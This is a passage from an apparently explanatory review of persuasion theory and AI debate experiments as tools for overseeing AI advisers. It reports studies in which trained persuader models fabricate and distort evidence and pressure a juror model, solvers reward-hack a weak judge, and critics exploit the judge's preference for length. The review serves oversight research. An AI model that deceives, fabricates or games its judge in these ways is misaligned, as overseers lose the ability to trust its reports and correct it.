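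She makes even this gain only if the adviser picks the policy that is best for her from those that serve it equally well, which is the case Yachbes and Tardos calculate. The adviser could also get five yes guesses by staying silent, because she is undecided about five of the facts and the model has her guess yes when undecided. She would then get only 3.1 right.

When the links between the facts are weak, she has even less to gain. Suppose every combination of facts is at least 95% as probable as it would be if the facts were independent. With ten facts, each with probability 0.3, the adviser can then add at most 0.3 right decisions.

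These results limit how much a misaligned adviser can help but don't establish any minimum benefit, so they are not safety guarantees, despite the paper's title. The doctor does no worse than she would alone because she can ignore the advice, but this protection depends on her knowing the prior and the adviser's policy.

### Rival advisers

One possible remedy is to consult a second adviser with different aims. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) found that competition does not always lead to more disclosure. They give a condition under which rivals, whatever their aims, reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded. Roughly, each adviser must be able on its own to add any evidence that would make the outcome more informative.

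Suppose the doctor also consults an AI from an insurer that wants as few prescriptions as possible, and either adviser can add evidence about any patient. She prescribes if she thinks the patient has at least a one-half chance of benefiting. If she thinks the chance is lower than that but above zero, the manufacturer's adviser gains by adding a test that sometimes raises it to one half. If she thinks it is at least one half but isn't certain, the insurer's adviser gains by adding a test that sometimes shows the drug won't work. One of them therefore has a reason to add evidence until she is certain about every patient, so she gets all ten decisions right. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, find that when advisers' interests are exactly opposed, there is always an equilibrium in which they reveal everything.

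Real advisers may share some of the human's aims but also have biases. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that competition can work with such advisers too. Their main condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs (a point in the payoffs' convex hull) equals the human's payoff, plus or minus a constant.

For example, suppose both advisers get 1 point for each right decision, but the manufacturer's adviser also gains 2 points for each prescription, while the insurer's loses 2. The biases cancel, so the average of the two payoffs is the number of right decisions.

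| What the doctor learns | Prescriptions | Right decisions | Manufacturer's adviser | Insurer's adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| What suits the manufacturer best | 6 | 7 | 19 | −5 |
| Everything | 3 | 10 | 16 | 4 |

If neither adviser told her anything, the manufacturer's adviser could gain 9 points by telling her everything. If she were writing six prescriptions, the insurer's adviser could gain 9 points the same way.

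The general proof extends this reasoning to any equilibrium. Either adviser could switch to telling the doctor everything, and she would then make the same decisions whichever one switched. In equilibrium neither wants to switch, so full disclosure would not raise either adviser's payoff, or the weighted average of the two. That average is her own payoff, so she must already be doing as well as she would with full disclosure. If the average matches her payoff only to within some error ε, she does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned adviser.

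The biases don't have to be equally strong to cancel. If the insurer's adviser lost only 1 point per prescription, they would cancel with a weight of 1/3 on the manufacturer's adviser and 2/3 on the insurer's. The doctor doesn't need to know the weights, which appear only in the proof.

Collina and colleagues prove the same bound for a human who evaluates all the advisers and then uses only the best one. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) also finds that two advisers are enough for full information when the human listens to just one. Collina and colleagues say that result relies on each adviser having some chance of being perfectly aligned.

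The advisers do have to respond to each other. If the manufacturer designed its AI as though the doctor would consult nobody else, the AI would recommend six prescriptions. An insurer that made the same assumption would have its AI give no advice, because the doctor prescribes nothing without it. If she consulted both, she would make only seven right decisions, even though the advisers' biases cancel. Collina and colleagues give a similar example in which a judge hears both a prosecutor and a defence lawyer and is right two times in three, no more often than if she convicted everyone.

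People may not reach the equilibrium either. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (2021), adding a second sender increased disclosure and the receiver's earnings but did not lead to full information.

### When the advisers share a bias

If the second adviser also gets 2 extra points per prescription, every weighted average of the two payoffs contains the same bias, and the condition fails. Full disclosure is still an equilibrium, because if both advisers reveal everything, neither can change what the doctor learns by withholding information alone. But each adviser gets 19 points when she makes six prescriptions and 16 when she knows everything, so neither has a reason to tell her more.

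A shared bias does no harm in this example if it is mild enough. An adviser that gets less than 1 extra point per prescription does best by revealing everything, even without a rival, because with each unnecessary prescription it loses more points for the wrong decision than it gains for the prescription.

Collina and colleagues illustrate their condition with drug companies whose AIs each favour the company's own products. Since only one company makes each drug, the biases about which drug to prescribe cancel. A shared bias towards prescribing something when the patient needs nothing would not cancel. AIs from different companies could also share a bias, since the companies may all benefit if people rely on their products more.

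The condition can also hold if every developer tries to match the human's goals and misses in a random direction, because the errors average out. Collina and colleagues give a sufficient number of advisers, although fewer may be enough. In the ten-patient example, 878 independently misaligned advisers would guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the doctor makes at least eight right decisions in equilibrium, only one more than she makes alone. The guarantee no longer holds if the errors have a common cause, such as shared training data.

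There is evidence that AI models share errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

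Choosing models from different developers may help less than one would hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If each accepts a quarter of false claims and r is the correlation between their errors,

chance that both accept a false claim = 0.25² + r × 0.25 × 0.75

Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, using one method of reading the models' judgments from their internal activity. With r at these values, the calculated rate of shared false acceptance is 13% within families and 11% across them. The measured rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly. The models' accuracy mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

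These three studies are only indirect evidence against the convex-hull condition, because they measure mistakes about facts and the condition concerns aims. Collina and colleagues tested the condition more directly, using opinion surveys that both people and nine language models had answered. The best weighted combination of models matched a person's answers better than any single model. In another test, they gave one model 100 versions of a prompt for rating films. The best combination had about 70% to 75% less squared error than the best single version, but a simple average did worse than that version. These results show that a group of models can come closer to someone's preferences than any of its members, but they don't show that the guarantee would be useful, because the theorem depends on the largest error in any situation, not the average.

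*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that competition can serve every user well if providers can tailor their policies to each user and the users' and providers' aims fit together in the right way. If each provider must use the same policy for everyone, users can learn essentially nothing in equilibrium, because a provider may withhold information from all of them to prevent some from acting on it. Personalisation, which is usually a worry in discussions of manipulation, can therefore help users in this setting.

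### What the doctor has to know

Like the judge, the doctor is protected from one biased source only if she knows its policy. If she wrongly believed the adviser was honest, it could get her to write all ten prescriptions, and she would make three right decisions instead of seven.

An overseer who doesn't know how her adviser selects evidence can make bad decisions even when the adviser shares her aims. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study an algorithm that picks a few items from a file for a person to read. Suppose it shows a doctor the patient's blood pressure if a drug would help and the patient's age if it wouldn't. A doctor who knows this rule can make the right decision every time, while one who doesn't may learn almost nothing from either number. They prove that a selection rule that is ideal for readers who know it can be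 arbitrarily bad for readers who ignore it. They recommend designing the rule for readers who take the items at face value, and such a rule is also much easier to compute.

She also needs the right prior. If she believes that 30% of patients would benefit and the true figure is 10%, the manufacturer's adviser, using the same policy as before, reduces her right decisions from nine in ten to about 6.1. A wrong prior can work in her favour. If the true figure is 60%, she would make only four right decisions in ten alone but about 8.3 with the adviser.

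The theory of rival advisers relies on even stronger assumptions. The overseer must combine everything the advisers tell her into correct probabilities, and the advisers must find an equilibrium. Yachbes and Tardos cite a proof that even working out one adviser's best reply to the others can be computationally intractable. Collina and colleagues offer a version of the theory for a human who honestly reports her expectations in each round of conversation and usually picks the best action. Its guarantee is very weak for conversations of realistic length. With two possible actions and a 5% chance of failure, their formula requires about 120 trillion rounds to limit the error in her estimates to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a worst-case figure, and real conversations might need far fewer rounds.

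All of these models also assume that the adviser doesn't lie. In a 2022 discussion on the forum LessWrong, Eric Neyman argued that this leaves out the harder problem, because whoever trains an AI can penalise it for withholding information, but getting it to tell the truth is harder. His point applies to developers who control the AI's reward, whereas the doctor is using someone else's model and can't penalise it for withholding information or for lying.

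Training an adviser only to persuade can make it less truthful. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from London's Old Bailey. The models were supposed to use only the evidence provided, but their reward depended almost entirely on how far they raised a juror model's belief in guilt. When that belief started at 0.1, fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six after 100 training steps. Some of the fabrication was not deliberate, since the models often failed to recognise their own fabrications as false. Teaching them to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest. The best balance between persuasiveness and honesty came from combining guidance on acceptable strategies, a few honest demonstrations and penalties for misconduct.

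## Judges who hear one AI advocate or two

The theory of advisers assumes that the overseer knows how each adviser chooses what to reveal, and updates correctly on what it is told. Researchers have also run experiments with judges who may do neither. Most of these experiments compare consultancy with debate. In consultancy, one AI argues for an answer, and the judge can usually question it before deciding. In debate, two AIs, often copies of the same model, argue for opposing answers, and each can point out what the other has left out.

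Consultancy measures the power of a lone chooser, because the experimenters usually decide at random whether the consultant argues for the right answer or the wrong one. A judge who always believed the consultant would be right half the time, and one who could always tell when the consultant was arguing for the wrong answer would always be right. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy to represent a worst case of training AI on human approval, in which the model learns only to sound right because people can't tell true answers from false ones.

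### Stories the judge cannot read

In the early experiments, the advocates had read a text that the judge had not. Michael and colleagues used science fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. Their advocates were people, mostly student debaters, who could argue freely and choose which passages to quote from the story. Software marked the genuine quotations. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates, with two advocates, and 74% of consultancies, with one. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

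*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as advocates on similar stories. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. Model judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time. Khan and colleagues also made the advocates more persuasive, for instance by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive consultants made model judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate, because the extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more than it helped the opponent.

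Part of debate's advantage comes from giving the judge information from a text it can't see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested model judges on nine tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate was at best slightly better than letting the judge answer alone. On the tasks with a hidden text, judges did no better after hearing a debate than after reading the text themselves.

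### Judges who already have an opinion

Most people have prior opinions about COVID-19, but not about an obscure science fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. Participants judged claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, before and after three rounds with one or two GPT-4o advocates. The share of correct judgments rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates between two advocates, but slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies with one.

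The overall change after consultancy is small, but Rahman and colleagues' figures show much larger changes when grouped by whether the consultant was right.

| The consultant argued for | Sessions | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| The wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

Judges agreed with the consultant's position 50% of the time before the session and 73% afterwards. Half of the judges who started with the right answer and met a consultant arguing for the wrong one changed their minds. Consultants were therefore persuasive whether they argued for the right answer or the wrong one, and their effects on accuracy cancelled out because they argued for the wrong one about half the time.

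An ordinary AI adviser chooses its own answer and may be right much more often than a consultant whose answer is assigned at random. If these judges had responded in the same way to a consultant that was right 90% of the time, they would have been right about 79% of the time, well above the 70% they reached with debate. They would have matched their debate score with a consultant that was right about 70% of the time. Random assignment therefore makes a lone adviser look less useful than many real ones would be. It is still a good test of how well judges are protected when the adviser is wrong, and it showed that these judges had little protection.

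Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". They ran five experiments with 507 people in all. They balanced each group so that about half began with a false general belief about the subject. The advocates were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. After a debate, the share of people who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while after a consultancy it went from 51.25% to 48.75%.

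The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the comparison with consultancy is less reliable than it appears. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference between their final scores is only about 1.2 standard errors. Combining the verdicts of several people who had seen a debate, with more weight given to the more confident people, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another produced no further improvement.

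### When a critic helps a model judge

Carro and colleagues found no such consistent benefit when language models were the judges. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Differences in starting accuracy may partly explain the contrast with people, since an able advocate for the wrong answer can lower a judge's accuracy much further from 85% than from 41%.

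The researchers also told some models to hold a true or a false general belief. Debate strengthened whichever belief Claude Sonnet 4 was given. Its accuracy rose slightly, to 93.4%, when the belief was true, and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. Because the model may have just been following an instruction, this is only weak evidence about how debate affects opinions that a model formed in training.

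*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used neither hidden text nor assigned sides. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its answer. In the debate version, a critic then decided for itself whether it agreed. A weaker model saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, and judged whether the answer was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge that always agreed would do badly.

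Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic told it. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge and seemed to make the judge check less. As judge, gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three that improved also involved the most capable models. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rebuttals had no measurable effect.

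These studies seem to differ partly because a second advocate helps most when it can bring out something the judge couldn't find alone, such as a passage in a story or an error in a program, and adds little otherwise. The gap between debate and consultancy also narrows when the consultant may pick its own side, because it then argues for the wrong answer less often. But in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, such a consultant convinced model judges as easily when it had picked the wrong answer as when it had picked the right one, so rewarding it for convincing them would reinforce its mistakes. Debate made the judges better at rejecting wrong choices but slightly worse at accepting right ones.

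### Overseers who expect the AI to be right

People who oversee a capable AI usually expect it to be right, so confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief, can make them more likely to accept its answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 people that a model was correct most of the time but not always. Each person answered four hard questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, and could discuss them with the model, GPT-3.5. The model's answers were right for three of the four. After talking to it, people were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its answer.

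Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate on questions the model had got wrong, but it brought no clear gain overall. It also made them defer less to the model. Someone who knows only that a model is right three times in four should multiply the odds of its answer by 3. On average, people who read both arguments multiplied them by about 2.9, and the others by about 5. The match with 3 may be partly luck, because participants weren't told the exact figure and also got other evidence from the conversation. The people who had read both arguments did slightly worse on a standard measure of how accurate probability estimates are.

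In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let people check a model's long answers with their own online research. Participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Looking for more evidence is usually good advice, but people who start from the AI's answer may choose searches and sources that support it.

Feedback can correct misplaced trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five questions with an AI adviser, one per conversation. The adviser built up a good or bad record over the first four conversations, and the fifth tested whether people still trusted it.

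| Adviser's record | Persuaded, with feedback | Persuaded, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

People came to distrust the bad adviser when they were told the right answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, the bad adviser was at least as persuasive as the good one, so people couldn't infer an adviser's reliability from the quality of its arguments alone. For a question with two answers, an adviser known to be always wrong would be as useful as one that is always right, because the listener could pick the other answer. But she has to find out which kind she has, and overseers most need help with questions where nobody can tell them the right answer afterwards.

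### Training advocates to win

Experiments with off-the-shelf models may understate the danger, because those models were not trained against the judge. When Wei and colleagues trained small models to prosecute historical cases, fabrication followed, and the models became much more persuasive. Before training, the two prosecutors raised a juror model's belief in guilt from 0.1 by 0.49 and 0.37. After training, both raised it by 0.86.

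The trained models fabricated evidence, and they also misrepresented genuine evidence more often and put more pressure on the juror to change its mind. These tactics were among those most strongly associated with large shifts in belief. Some legitimate tactics, such as logical argument, also did well, but the reward did not distinguish these from illegitimate ones. The models fabricated more against a sceptical juror than a neutral one, and they also fabricated evidence when selling houses and giving nutritional advice, tasks they had not been trained on.

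Telling the models which tactics were acceptable, or first training them on honest examples, helped at the start, but the effect wore off as the models practised. Penalties for misconduct had a more lasting effect. They cut the number of forbidden tactics per case by more than half over 200 rounds of training, and by 60% to 72% when the models had also learned from a stronger model's honest examples. The penalties worked better against coercion than against distortion, and the models gained much less persuasive power than they would have without penalties.

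An opponent can also restrain a model by making misconduct less likely to succeed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. When the solver had no opponent, the judge approved more and more of its solutions while fewer of them were correct. When the researchers also trained the same model as a critic, rewarding it when the judge rejected a solution, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic. Without the critic it fell, and a developer with no answer key would not have known when to stop training.

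This worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. They suspect that debate training will lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words solved the problem, but they could prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

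### How the shifts compare with a Bayesian judge's

A Bayesian judge with an accurate prior who knows how her advisers choose their arguments never expects to do worse by listening. But the accuracy of Rahman and colleagues' mainstream judges fell from 63.4% to 56.0% after consultancy. This result is only suggestive, since the drop is about 1.8 standard errors even if every session counts as independent.

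| Judges | What happened | Limit for a Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| Right about a COVID-19 claim, then met a wrong consultant | 51% switched to the wrong answer | 64% if they began 61% sure, 43% if 70%, 11% if 90% |
| At least 95% sure after a debate between people | 12% were wrong | 5% wrong |
| Juror model that started at 0.1, after hearing a trained prosecutor | Average belief in guilt was 0.96 | Average of 0.1 |

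The first row uses the bound for false hypotheses and assumes that judges switch at even odds. About 61% of these judges' initial answers were correct, and if they had been only that confident, a perfectly rational judge could have switched just as often. If they were 90% sure, they switched far more often than the bound allows. Rahman and colleagues asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, but those ratings can't be probabilities, because some people gave less than 40 to the answer they had just chosen out of two.

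The second row, from Michael and colleagues, can be judged without a prior, since someone who is 95% sure should be wrong at most one time in twenty. It is the clearest sign of overconfidence in the table, though it covers only part of a sample of 154 debates. The large gap in the third row may partly reflect the juror's prior. The experimenters told the juror to start at 0.1, and if that was too low, even a perfect Bayesian's belief would drift upwards. The comparison with the same models before training is more telling, because the cases had the same evidence and the average was 0.47 or 0.59. The prosecutors' claims had changed, and a juror who knew how the prosecutors had been trained would have discounted those claims.

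The limits also describe what the best possible chooser could achieve, so a smaller shift doesn't prove that a judge reasoned well. Michael and colleagues' judges began at even odds, where the theory sets no useful limit on how often an adviser could persuade them.

Real judges may also make errors like those of the judges who took the square root of the likelihood ratio or of the prior odds. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, simulated several kinds of judge, including one that follows Grether's model, which covers both errors:

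posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

A Bayesian has α and β both equal to 1. If β is 2, the judge overreacts: evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 moves her as far as a ratio of 9 would move a Bayesian. An advocate's highest chance of raising her belief in a false claim from 0.1 to 0.5 then rises from 11% to 33%. Small models that Cheng and colleagues trained to persuade a variety of judges shifted beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only against Bayesians. An advocate can therefore persuade more effectively by learning how judges depart from Bayes' rule, although the gain here was modest.

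### Does debate protect judges?

The best argument that a second advocate helps is about omission. A lone consultant can leave out the decisive passage, and the judge may never ask about it, but an opponent who has read the same story has every reason to quote it. This fits the theory of rival advisers, in which opposed interests lead to full disclosure. Debates between people also took fewer rounds than consultancies (2.7 against 4) and left judges better calibrated. Among sessions with mainstream judges in Rahman and colleagues' study, 8.6% of debates ended with the judge switching from a correct view to a mistaken one, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Khan and colleagues' results also suggest that judges could become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive, which would be useful for overseeing increasingly capable AI.

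The argument against debate is that it moves the problem from missing evidence to the judge's ability to weigh what she hears. In the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge missed a clear argument 38% of the time, and the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition 29% of the time. Debate also relies on truth being easier to defend than falsehood, but Jones and colleagues found this advantage only when people were already very confident in their position. Two copies of one model may share a blind spot, and then neither will mention it. A critic that has learned to exploit the judge is as dangerous as a dishonest consultant, except that it makes her reject good answers instead of accepting bad ones.

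On balance, the evidence supports using debate to protect judges, especially human ones, from a lone advocate who may be hiding something. The evidence is weaker for AI judges, and nobody has tested human judges against debaters trained as hard as Wei and colleagues' prosecutors.

Some claims allow a stronger protection that works even against a lone adviser. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a reviewer who accepts a claim only after it has passed enough checks, each with a known chance of exposing a falsehood. Suppose an AI claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers. A standard test multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the results, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. A false claim has at most about a 3% chance of passing five such tests, each with a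 new random column.

Zhang and colleagues' bound allows for the reviewer's mistakes. If she overlooks one mismatch in ten, a wrong product can pass each test with a probability of up to 0.55, and she needs six tests to keep the risk of accepting it below 5%. More tests also raise the risk of rejecting a correct product. If she wrongly sees a mismatch in 2% of tests on a correct product, she will reject it 11% of the time over six tests. Unlike the p/q ceiling, this guarantee doesn't depend on her prior or on knowing the adviser's strategy, because the adviser can't predict the random numbers. But it only applies to claims she can check with random tests, and no such test exists for a character's motives in a story or for most disputed claims about public health.
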